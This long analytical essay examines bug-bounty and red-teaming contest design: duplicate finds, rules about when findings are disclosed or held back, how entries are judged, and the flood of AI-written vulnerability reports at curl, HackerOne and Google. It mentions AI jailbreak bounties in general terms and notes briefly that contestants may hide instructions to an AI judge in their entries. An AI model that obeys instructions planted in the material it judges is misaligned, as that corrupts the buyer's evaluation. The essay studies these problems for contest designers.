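Twenty contestants make 104 valid finds, but these cover only about 13 distinct flaws, of which about 3 are hard. The other 91 finds (87%) are duplicates. The first five contestants find nearly all the easy flaws, and the next fifteen mostly find the same ones again. A twenty-first contestant would add, on average, 5.2 finds but only 0.13 of a new flaw. If contestants report everything they find, someone has to check all of it, along with the invalid reports that this model leaves out.

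A manager could use the same twenty people better. Suppose five search for all flaws while the other fifteen look only for hard ones, and this focus raises each of the fifteen's chance of finding any given hard flaw from 2% to 10%. Together the twenty would find about 18 distinct flaws, 8 of them hard, and make only 41 finds, counting duplicates. A buyer running a contest can't assign people this way, so it has to make the hard flaws worth looking for.

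Real contestants may also duplicate each other's work more than the model assumes. People who have read the same guides or run the same automated tools tend to find and miss the same flaws. If twenty people run one tool in the same way, the buyer may get little more than it would from one of them.

### Paying only the first person to report

A buyer who offered $1,000 for each valid find, including duplicates, would pay the twenty contestants in this example about $104,000. Paying only the first person to report each flaw would reduce the total to about $13,300.

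The first-reporter rule also changes which flaws people look for. A contestant working alone has a 50% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding a hard one, so looking for the easy flaw is worth 25 times as much. When twenty equally fast contestants compete under this rule, each can expect about $50 from an easy flaw and $17 from a hard one, a ratio of three to one. The buyer could remove the remaining difference by paying three times as much for hard flaws, if it could tell which ones were hard. If it paid for duplicate reports, the ratio would stay at 25 to one however many people took part.

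However, the rule also rewards speed, so contestants have reason to start as soon as a bounty opens and to report a flaw before working out how far it extends. It also makes their income unpredictable. In the example, each person makes 5.2 valid finds on average but gets paid for only two-thirds of one. After several duplicates in a row, a skilled contestant may reasonably decide to work on something else.

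Data from HackerOne are consistent with people moving on in this way. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed rewards from 35 public bounty programmes. Most programmes had a burst of finds within weeks of launch, after which the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. With that decline, a programme gets about 40% as many rewarded finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many in its fifty-second.

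Individual contestants also had falling returns within a single programme. Maillart and colleagues compared how often people reached a given number of finds with how much they had earned by then. Earnings rose with each additional find, but the chance of getting that far fell faster. They estimated that aiming for twice as many finds lowered a contestant's expected payoff by about 27% within one programme, but raised it by about 14% across all programmes together. These estimates leave out the cost of searching, which the data don't record, but they help to explain why people spread their work over many programmes.

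New programmes drew people away from old ones. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' statistical model, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. The oldest programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, although the researchers had expected them to lose the most. They recommend recruiting new people instead of trying to keep those who have already done well, because each person brings different skills and soon runs out of flaws those skills can uncover. They also suggest publicising major software updates and temporarily raising rewards when these come out.

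In the study, programmes with twice as many contestants had slightly more than twice as many rewarded finds, which seems to contradict the duplication model's prediction of diminishing returns. But this compares different programmes, and a large company with a lot of changing software has more flaws to find and also attracts more people. The data also cover only rewarded reports, so they leave out contestants who found only duplicates and can't show what share of valid reports were duplicates. A buyer who wants that figure needs the platform's records of rejected reports.

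A different pricing rule could reduce the rush for easy flaws. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment for a bounty that starts low and rises steadily until someone reports a flaw. Contestants who wait can earn more, but may lose the payment if a rival reports first. They would probably report easy flaws early, while the price is low, leaving the higher payments for flaws that take longer to find. The buyer would still have to choose the starting price and the rate of increase without knowing how hard the flaws are to find or how often contestants will find the same ones.

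### When duplicates are useful

A duplicate submission can confirm that a flaw is real and that more than one person can exploit it. It also helps the buyer decide what to fix first. If ten of twenty contestants find the same jailbreak, an outside attacker is likely to find it too.

Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search separately, one finding 12 flaws and the other 10, with 6 found by both. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

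This method can badly underestimate the number of flaws when some are much easier to find than others. If the twenty contestants in the earlier example formed two teams of ten, each team would find about 12 flaws, including about 10 easy ones that both teams found. The formula would estimate a total of about 13.5 flaws when the teams had already found 13.3, so the buyer would think the search was nearly complete even though almost seven hard flaws remained.

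The number of flaws that only one person has found is a safer guide. In the example, about 2.7 of the hard flaws would have one finder and about 0.5 would have exactly two. Squaring the first number and dividing by twice the second gives an estimate of about seven undiscovered flaws, which is nearly right. The numbers in a single contest would be too small for a precise estimate, but several flaws with only one finder each would still be a sign that more remain.

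All of these estimates need independent searches and a record of who found what. A bounty that pays only the first reporter undermines both, since people have no reason to report a flaw they know someone else has reported. A buyer who wants to know how many flaws remain unfound could pay a small amount for duplicates during a fixed period, or hire two teams to search separately.

### Rewarding different approaches

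If contestants all take the same approach, the buyer gains little from having many of them. *Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2019) studies contests in which nobody knows beforehand which approach will work best. One of its examples is the Longitude Prize of 1714, offered for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Some contestants tried to calculate it from the moon's position, while others tried to build a clock that stayed accurate on a voyage, and the clock succeeded. The buyer benefited from having both attempts because it could wait to see which worked.

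A fixed prize may not produce this variety. Suppose one approach to attacking a model has a 60% chance of working and another has an independent 30% chance. Two contestants compete for a single prize, which they split if both succeed. If both choose the better approach, each can expect 30% of the prize. A contestant who switched to the other approach could expect only 21%, so neither switches. The buyer then has a 60% chance of getting a working attack, compared with 72% if the contestants had tried different approaches.

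Letina and Schmutzler find that the best contest for the buyer is a "bonus tournament", in which contestants can ask for either a low price or a high one. Their basic model has two equally capable contestants. A contestant whose result is far better than the rival's can ask for the high price and still win. Such a gap is more likely when the two take different approaches, so each has a reason not to copy the other.

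In the example with two lines of attack, the buyer could get a similar effect by paying a bonus to anyone who succeeds when the other contestant fails. The bonus would have to be at least 75% of the basic prize to make the less promising approach worth trying. A bonus of that size would raise the buyer's expected payment from 60% of the basic prize to about 113%, partly because the contestant on the more promising approach would often collect it too. The buyer's chance of success would rise by 12 percentage points, so the bonus is worth paying only if a working attack is worth more than about 4.4 times the basic prize.

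A cheaper option may be to offer separate prizes for different kinds of attack, or to give marks for novelty, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss contest. Both require the buyer to decide what counts as different. For jailbreaks, the buyer again faces the problem of telling a new method from a reworded old one.

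## What contestants reveal and when, and why they hold findings back

Contestants often have reasons not to report every flaw as soon as they find it, though the duplication model assumed that they do. They might hide progress so that rivals don't copy it or work harder in response. They might delay reporting a finished finding because the reward may go up. Others might never report a finding, and instead sell it or keep it for their own use. A buyer has to consider these behaviors together, because a rule that discourages one can encourage another.

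### When keeping successes secret gets more work done

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) studies contests in which nobody knows at the start whether the task is possible. The buyer can announce each success immediately or keep it secret until the deadline. It can also give the whole prize to the first person who succeeds, or share it equally among everyone who succeeds by the deadline.

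Their simplest example has two contestants and two periods. Suppose a company offers $100,000 for a universal jailbreak, and there is a 50% chance that one exists. A week of work costs each contestant $9,000 and, if the jailbreak exists, gives them a 60% chance of finding it. The contest lasts two weeks, and the company gains nothing from a second success.

A contestant who finds nothing in the first week lowers their estimate of the chance that a jailbreak exists from 50% to about 29%. If they also learn that the rival found nothing, the estimate falls to about 14%. The table shows the average value of a second week of work to a contestant who failed in the first, if the rival keeps working too.

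| Contest | Value of a second week | Is it worth $9,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, winner-take-all | $5,800 if the rival also failed | No |
| Secret, winner-take-all | $4,800 | No |
| Public, equal shares | $5,800 if the rival failed, $30,000 if the rival succeeded | Only if the rival succeeded |
| Secret, equal shares | $9,900 | Yes |

In the public winner-take-all contest, both contestants give up after a week without a success. Keeping successes secret without splitting the prize makes this worse, because the rival may already have won all of it. Splitting the prize while keeping successes public doesn't help either. A contestant who sees the rival succeed learns that a jailbreak exists and tries for half the prize, but the company no longer needs the work.

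If the company keeps successes secret and splits the prize between contestants who succeed, a second week of work becomes worthwhile for a contestant who has failed so far. The rival may have succeeded, which would mean that a jailbreak exists and half the prize is still available. This raises the company's chance of getting a jailbreak from 42% to about 49% for the same prize.

In the full model, work is continuous. Let w be the prize, c the cost of working for one unit of time, and λ the rate at which a contestant succeeds if the task is possible. With two contestants, secret equal sharing is better exactly when

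λw/2 > c

This means half the prize would be enough to keep someone working if they knew the task was possible. With N contestants, secret equal sharing is the best of the disclosure rules that Halac and colleagues compare if λw/N is greater than c. If even half the prize isn't enough, a public winner-take-all contest is best. Between these two cases, the best contest may start as public and winner-take-all, then switch to secret equal sharing if nobody has succeeded by a set date.

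The result depends on contestants learning from one another's failures. Halac and colleagues find that if contestants already know the task is possible, secrecy has no benefit and a public winner-take-all contest is always an optimal choice.

Secrecy also has to last until the deadline. A successful contestant might announce the success to discourage rivals, but rivals would also learn from it that the task is possible. When λw/N is at least c, the news always makes rivals work more, so the contestant has no reason to share it. A company running a jailbreak contest would also have to leave the version being tested unchanged until the contest ended, because fixing the flaw would reveal that someone had found it.

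The best timing of announcements depends on the buyer's aim. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) recommends that a buyer who wants the most total effort say nothing in an early phase and then announce each success immediately. In this contest, the prize works like a raffle in which people who succeed early get more tickets.

### Leaderboards on Kaggle

Kaggle contests usually rank teams by score instead of requiring a single success. A public leaderboard shows teams how far behind they are, which may make them give up or work harder. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests with an average of 894 teams and prizes averaging about $30,500. They modelled how a team decides after each submission whether another is worth making, fitted the model to the data, and simulated the same contests without a leaderboard.

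On average, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. The extra submissions came mostly from stronger teams. In about a fifth of the contests, however, the best score was lower with the leaderboard. In the original records, submissions fell by about 2% overall after an entry that clearly raised the top score, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more.

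Lemus and Marshall also ran a randomised experiment with 220 students, inviting five to each of 44 contests and offering a $50 gift card for the best predictions. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions each, compared with about 8 in those without, and their best scores were significantly higher. The task was simple and lasted ten days, so the effect could be quite different in months of safety research.

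A team that expects a high score to spur its rivals has reason to submit its best work as late as possible. Lemus and Marshall found no sign that Kaggle teams do this. After the first quarter of a contest, entries that clearly raised the top score arrived at a fairly steady rate. The researchers suggest that teams either don't think strategically or don't know how good an entry is until Kaggle scores it. Someone attacking a chat model has less to gain from submitting early than a Kaggle team does, because they can usually see at once whether the attack worked.

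### Holding back entries in the Netflix Prize

Some of the leading teams in the Netflix Prize held entries back. Netflix, then a film rental company, offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Under the rules (Netflix, 2006), once a team appeared to reach the target, everyone had 30 days to submit more entries. The best score on hidden data would win, with ties going to the earlier entry. Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year.

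*The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) describes the finish of the first Progress Prize, in 2007. Bell and two colleagues at AT&T Labs, competing as BellKor, had led for most of the summer while keeping their best entry in reserve. They submitted it only when two rival teams merged and jumped to second place the day before the deadline. Two other rivals then merged and tied BellKor with an entry that had arrived 72 seconds earlier. BellKor won with one more submission, by 8.43% to 8.38%.

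In June 2009, a larger team that included BellKor's members passed the 10% mark. Sill (2010) recalls in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* that about 30 rivals then joined forces as The Ensemble. They kept the new name off the leaderboard so that the leaders wouldn't feel threatened and recruit more people. By the Thursday before the Sunday deadline, they had an entry good enough for first place. They debated whether to reveal it. Doing so might spur the leaders on, but waiting might cost them the publicity of taking the lead. They submitted it on Saturday afternoon.

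The leaders matched this score on Sunday. The Ensemble then sent in a better entry with four minutes left, according to Gizmodo. The teams' final entries scored the same on the hidden data, and BellKor's team won because its entry had arrived 20 minutes earlier.

A late entry doesn't prove that a team was holding back. TechNewsWorld reported that the winners said they found their last improvement with only 30 minutes to go. The Ensemble had planned a last-minute submission, but its members were still improving their software in the final minutes. A clearer case of holding back is the two days The Ensemble waited before revealing its lead. The leaders were also keeping their newest methods secret, and one of them told IEEE Spectrum that they would reveal them only if they won.

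Netflix probably lost little from a two-day delay. If the finding had been a jailbreak for a model already in use, the model's developer would have spent those two days without knowing that its safeguards had failed.

### Letting contestants see one another's solutions

A leaderboard shows scores but not the methods behind them. Researchers used Topcoder to test what happens when contestants can also read one another's solutions during a contest. The 733 people who signed up had two weeks to write software that analysed genetic sequences for Harvard Medical School. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of similar size and skill, each with $2,000 in prizes.

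In the secret group, contestants saw only scores and rankings. In the open group, they could read every submission as soon as it arrived, and half the money went to people whose work had helped the top finishers. The mixed group kept solutions secret for the first week and shared them in the second.

| | Secret | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
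| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The open group had fewer participants, and they reported working about 10 hours each, compared with 14 in the secret group. Yet the open group produced the best solution. Of its 33 active contestants, 30 read other people's submissions, an average of 34 each. They mostly settled on approaches that had already scored well and improved them.

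The researchers ran each set of rules only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. The task also allowed steady improvement, and one very good program was enough. A buyer that wants a better filter for dangerous answers may be in a similar position. Open solutions suit a jailbreak contest less well, because the buyer usually wants a wide range of attacks. Sharing each attack would also give working jailbreaks to everyone who signed up.

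### Waiting for a higher reward

Contestants in a bounty can choose when to report, and the reward may change while they wait. Suppose that the reward is B now and will be B′ later. Let q be the chance that a rival reports the flaw or the buyer fixes it in the meantime. Someone who waits gets B′ with probability 1 − q and otherwise gets nothing, so waiting is worth (1 − q)B′ on average. A risk-neutral contestant should report now if

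B ≥ (1 − q)B′

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. The increase covered GPT‑5.5, which contestants were already testing, as well as the newer GPT‑5.6. Someone who already had a GPT‑5.5 jailbreak and foresaw the increase would have gained on average by waiting if the chance of losing the reward by waiting was below one half. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

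According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), applications had opened on April 23, 11 weeks before the increase. A 50% chance of losing the reward over those 11 weeks works out to about 6% a week. A contestant who found a jailbreak at the start and thought the weekly risk was lower than that would have done better to wait.

Few people could have been sure of the increase, though. If a contestant thought there was a 20% chance that the reward would double and an 80% chance that it would stay the same, the expected later reward was $30,000. Waiting would then have paid only if q was below one in six. A contestant who dislikes risk would need better odds.

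In November 2026, OpenAI announced higher payouts in its separate security bounty, Pogorelec reported. Regularly raising rewards attracts more work, but each increase may also make contestants more willing to hold findings until the next one.

### Selling a finding or keeping it

A contestant may also be able to sell a finding to someone else. Let S be the sale price minus the cost of finding a buyer and any legal risk. Reporting now is most profitable only if B is at least as large as both S and (1 − q)B′.

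For ordinary software, S can be large because brokers buy unreported flaws and sell them to clients, such as governments, who want the flaws to stay unfixed. Jailbreaks probably lose resale value faster, because the developer may replace the model within months and each additional person using a jailbreak gives the developer another chance to notice it. Some contestants may also prefer to publish a jailbreak for the attention, or keep it to use the model without restrictions.

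Lemus and Marshall cite a model by Ding and Wolfstetter in which contestants hold back their best solutions and negotiate a sale to the organiser after the contest ends. People with exceptional results have the most reason to do this, because a fixed prize limits what they can earn by entering. The organiser then has to choose a winner from weaker entries.

The Netflix Prize rules reduced the temptation to hold findings back by requiring only a non-exclusive licence, so winners could also sell their methods to other companies. A buyer can't let someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak sell it to others in the same way.

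### Rules that discourage withholding

Paying only the first person to report makes waiting riskier. If five rivals each have a 13% chance of finding and reporting a flaw before the reward doubles, the chance that at least one of them does so is about one half, and waiting no longer raises the expected reward. If a rival has already found the flaw and is also waiting, both will report when the reward goes up, and only one will get the money. But the rule has little effect on someone who is confident that nobody else can find the flaw, as may be the case with the most unusual and valuable findings.

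To discourage contestants from holding findings back in the hope of a higher reward, a buyer could promise to pay earlier reporters the difference if it raises the reward within, say, six months. Contestants would then have no reason to wait for an increase in that period. The buyer would pay more for findings it already had, but it would receive them sooner.

**Rewards that fall or expire** also make waiting less attractive. OpenAI ended testing of GPT‑5.5 on July 27, 2026, so a jailbreak that worked only on that model earned nothing after that date. However, someone who finds a flaw too late to finish the report before the reward expires may prefer to sell it. Falling rewards also conflict with the proposal, described earlier, for a bounty that starts low and rises until someone reports a hard flaw.

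**Milestone prizes tied to sharing** pay contestants to reveal progress before the contest ends. To collect a Progress Prize, a team had to beat the previous benchmark by at least 1%, license its method to Netflix, and describe it in enough detail for others to reproduce the results. This helped other contestants, including Sill, who joined nearly two years into the contest and used BellKor's first paper as a guide. He later judged that The Ensemble's solution used more of its rivals' original work than they had used of The Ensemble's.

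A milestone prize has to be large enough to make up for the advantage the winner gives away by publishing. When the final prize is $1 million, a $50,000 milestone prize is worth accepting only if publishing lowers a team's chance of winning by less than five percentage points. BellKor's members shared in both Progress Prizes and still shared in the grand prize, but they came close to losing the $1 million to a team that had used their papers.

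A buyer using the mid-contest prizes that Lemus and Marshall tested would still have to require contestants to share their progress if it wanted others to build on it.

Credit for partial results helps when a contestant has found something useful but hasn't met the full standard. Suppose a contestant has a prompt that gets answers to three of five forbidden questions, and a 20% chance of developing it into a universal jailbreak worth $50,000. If the company blocks the prompt as soon as it is reported, the contestant gives up an expected $10,000 by reporting it, so a partial award would have to be at least that much. The company could pay less if it left the test version unchanged, because the contestant could then report the prompt and keep working on it.

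The award also needs to be predictable. The 2025 biology bounty had a fixed second prize, but OpenAI's 2026 terms offer only unspecified smaller awards at the company's discretion, so a contestant can't tell whether a partial report is worth making. With fixed awards, however, contestants may split one finding into several reports to collect more than one award.

### When the buyer keeps findings secret

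Buyers also withhold information. OpenAI's terms for the GPT‑5.5 bounty placed all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. It still required an agreement when it turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme in July 2026.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A prompt that makes a model help with biological weapons is dangerous to publish, and so are the answers it produces. The model's developer may need weeks to fix the problem, and the same method may work on other developers' models. Companies might also refuse to run these programmes, or give contestants less access, if they couldn't control what happened to the results.

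But if the company keeps everything secret, outsiders can't tell how many people tried to break its safeguards, how many succeeded, or whether the company fixed what they found. Other developers can't check their own models for the same weaknesses. Contestants can't build a public reputation from their work, so some may want more money for it or choose another programme.

Some testers can publish at least part of what they find. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when its separate biological filters were turned off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards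 had refused throughout. SecureBio published the report about two weeks after the model's release.

SecureBio was doing an independent assessment, not competing for a bounty, but the example shows that a company can let testers describe a weakness and how it was fixed. A bounty agreement could keep working prompts and dangerous answers secret while letting the company or contestants publish how many people took part, how many succeeded, and whether the company had fixed the flaws. This information would give an attacker little help. The agreement could also let contestants publish their methods after a fixed period, except any that still worked on other models.

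## How entries are judged, and the cost of bad ones

Paying for results works only if the buyer can recognise a result. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each flaw found in its software, and its reviewers wrongly accept 10% of false reports. A false report earns $100 on average, so anyone who can write one for less than that has reason to keep sending them. If the reviewers also wrongly reject 40% of genuine reports, a genuine report earns only $600 on average, and a contestant who must spend $700 to find a flaw will stop looking. The company therefore gets more false reports and fewer genuine ones for the same advertised price.

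### Four ways to judge an entry

Automatic scoring is the cheapest method. A program compares each entry with a known answer, or runs it and measures the result, so a thousand entries cost little more to judge than ten. But contestants try to raise their score, which may leave out part of what the buyer wants. For example, if a company scores safety filters only on how many harmful questions they block, a filter that blocks every question gets full marks, so the company has to include harmless questions in the test too.

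Exact scoring also rewards shortcuts. In capture-the-flag hacking contests, competitors earn points by finding a short piece of text, the flag, hidden in each puzzle. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that completed a 400-point exercise in analysing an unfamiliar program in under seven minutes. It did so by searching the file for readable text containing the word "flag". A hint in the puzzle pointed to this shortcut, but an agent would have earned the same points by using a shortcut the organisers had overlooked.

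A hidden test set prevents contestants from tuning their entries to the visible data. If a program answers 80% of questions correctly, its score on a 1,000-question test varies with the choice of questions, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If a team submits 100 equally good versions that make their mistakes independently and keeps the best, its visible score will be about 3.2 points too high on average, and that gain will disappear on new questions. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

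*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect in more than a hundred Kaggle contests by comparing public leaderboards with final results on hidden data. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, so public scores were usually a fair guide to how programs did on new data. This is less reassuring for language models, which may have seen the test questions during training. Sculley and colleagues (2025) argued that such leakage is the most important and difficult problem in evaluating generative AI, and that contests have developed good defences against it.

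An expert panel can judge qualities that no formula covers, such as whether an argument is new, but judges make errors. In the earlier table, the best of 100 entries was 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If one judge's errors vary as much as the entries do, the entry with the highest mark is on average only 1.77 above the mean. The winner of a perfectly judged contest with ten entries would average 1.54, so the single judge's errors remove about three-quarters of the benefit of having 90 more entries. Averaging the marks of three such judges raises the figure for 100 entries to 2.17 but triples the reading.

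Contestants can also write to suit the judges' known tastes, or exaggerate. The free program curl, which transfers data over the internet, receives a great many reports of security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

An AI judge can read every entry cheaply. But contestants can run a similar model themselves and revise an entry until it gets a high mark, or hide instructions to the judge in the text. AI models can also misjudge how much a finding matters. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) that a scanning service run by Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, sent in November. The curl maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs,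 three were not bugs at all, and the proposed fix for the last one would have created the flaw it was meant to remove.

The scanner therefore found something that needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases, but usually rated its severity wrongly. Part of the disagreement arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Still, a buyer who lets an AI model decide which reports deserve a large reward relies on the same kind of judgement.

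### What a valid finding costs

If a share p of incoming reports is valid, the buyer has to check 1/p reports, on average, to get one valid finding. If each check costs c and the bounty is B, a valid finding costs

B + c/p

The table uses a checking cost of $200 per report.

| Valid share | Reports checked per valid finding | Cost of checking them | Total with a $1,000 bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $400 | $1,400 |
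| 15% | 6.7 | $1,333 | $2,333 |
| 5% | 20 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $20,000 | $21,000 |

When the valid share, p, falls from 15% to 5%, the total cost more than doubles, even though the bounty stays the same. Duplicates also take time to check, so p should count only the findings the buyer pays for.

Another report is worth checking only if p(V − B) > c, where p is the probability that the report is valid, V is the value of a valid finding to the buyer, B is the bounty, and c is the cost of checking. If a valid finding is worth $6,000, the bounty is $1,000, and each check costs $200, the buyer breaks even when 4% of reports are valid.

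For a contestant, a report is worth sending when qB is greater than s, where q is the chance that the report is valid, B is the bounty and s is the cost of producing the report. When a plausible report took $500 worth of work, it needed more than a 50% chance of being valid to justify competing for a $1,000 bounty. If an AI tool can write one for $1, any report with more than a 0.1% chance is worth sending, and the buyer still spends $200 checking it.

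Sorting reports can cost far more than producing them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, sorting them cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

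The cost of a check also depends on the report. A reviewer can dismiss obvious nonsense in minutes, but a convincing false report may take days, and Stenberg finds that higher-quality reports take longer to process. If better reports tripled both the cost of a check (c) and the share of reports that are valid (p), the checking cost per valid finding would not change.

### What happened to curl's bounty

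The curl project opened its bounty in April 2019. Stenberg told the technology news site The Stack that it had uncovered about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards. That is roughly $1,150 per vulnerability. For years most of the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, so curl mainly contributed its maintainers' time.

According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), curl had a security team of seven experienced maintainers, one of whom usually responded to a new report within an hour. Assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and typically occupied several people. A checking cost of $200 is probably too low for this work.

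For years, more than 15% of reports were genuine. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) put the share for 2025 at about 5% as of July. He classed about 20% of submissions as "AI slop", meaning worthless text written by AI. About three-quarters were invalid but not obviously AI-written, though he suspected AI in many of those too. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) put the genuine share for the whole year below 5%. Even at $200 a check, the fall from 15% to 5% would have added $2,667 to the cost of each valid finding, more than twice the average bounty.

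At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send invented ones. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Reports fell substantially. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* suggests the move may have been partly responsible, since some people might not yet have worked out where to send reports. GitHub lacked tools the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports and label them as invalid. On March 1, curl returned to HackerOne, still without offering money.

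According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, published in April 2026, reports were then coming in at about twice the 2025 rate, and curl confirmed 15–16% of them. If it confirmed 5% in 2025, it was receiving genuine vulnerabilities at about six times that year's rate. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI.

It is unclear whether curl's reports improved because ending the bounty drove away people who were guessing. Curl changed its payments and its reporting platform at the same time, then changed the platform again a month later, while AI models were quickly getting better at finding flaws. Asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

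Money can't fully explain the earlier flood either. HackerOne's figures for the year before the bounty ended showed no comparable rise at Ruby and Rails, two other open-source projects that paid bounties. The case shows that people will send many good reports without a bounty, but not how many more they would have sent with one.

As reports improved, each finding took less work, but the maintainers had more work in total because they had to check twice as many reports and fix far more flaws. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Curl then began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that volunteers could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

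The flow of reports has remained uneven. Curl received eight reports in the week to November 21 and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. Two weeks later it had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication and had put off 25 more findings from Anthropic's scanner until after its next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

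### The pauses at HackerOne and Google

On March 27, 2026, HackerOne also paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund behind curl's old rewards. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had relied on the fund since 2016 and paused its own bounty as a result, as it explained in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

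HackerOne said in its notice that 80% of the fund's rewards went to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them, and that AI is making discovery faster and broader. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* points out that HackerOne's statements leave its exact concern unclear. It might be worried about worthless reports, or about more good reports than anyone can pay for and fix. The notice mentions the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, so the second concern is probably at least part of the reason for the pause.

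If a fix costs f, the full cost of dealing with a valid finding is B + c/p + f. If AI makes flaws cheaper to find but people still have to check and repair them, a buyer with a fixed budget should spend less on bounties and more on maintainers.

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software bounty. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had warned in March of a surge in AI-generated reports, some of them about bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

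The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Google still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which let attackers tamper with software before it reaches users (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Google's rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337. Curl paid nothing, and Stenberg said in the same month that its share of slop remained low. This suggests that money attracts bad reports even now that AI tools are better, but the evidence is weak because the two organisations cover different software and may define "invalid" differently. Google might count many of the accurate but trivial bug reports curl receives as invalid.

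### Ways to reduce the number of bad reports

**Fees and deposits** make a contestant think twice about sending a doubtful report. With a deposit D that the buyer returns only for valid reports, a report is worth sending when

qB − (1 − q)D > s

If the bounty is $1,000 and a report costs $1 to write, a $50 deposit makes the report worth sending only if it has at least about a 5% chance of being valid. A $200 deposit, equal to the cost of checking a report, raises this threshold to about 17%. A $50 fee has nearly the same effect as a $50 deposit but also takes money from people with genuine findings.

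These figures assume that contestants know their chances, but a beginner may believe a confident, false report written by an AI. Deposits also exclude people who can't spare the money, and a buyer who keeps forfeited deposits profits from rejecting reports. Sending the forfeited money to a charity would remove that incentive. Curl's maintainers decided against charging because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings would stay away.

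**Reputation thresholds** screen contestants by their record instead of their money. Node.js requires a HackerOne Signal of at least 1.0, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. Signal is a person's average reputation points per report. Under HackerOne's scoring, a person needs half of their reports to be valid if the rest lose five points each, but only one in seven if the rest neither gain nor lose points.

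Newcomers have no Signal score, so since February 2026 they have had to contact the Node.js team through a chat service instead. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js, still counted 65 reports in March, compared with an average of about 15 a month over two years. There might have been more without the Signal threshold, but it clearly doesn't stop experienced contestants with AI tools from sending a lot of reports.

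**Submission caps** make contestants choose what to send. Someone with fifty AI-written reports and a limit of five will probably send the ones that look best, which raises the share of valid reports if they can tell good from bad. Stenberg reports that curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once. People can get around a cap by opening several accounts, and a strict cap would also hold back the most productive contestants. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, reports that the security company Aisle found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year with AI tools and a team of engineers.

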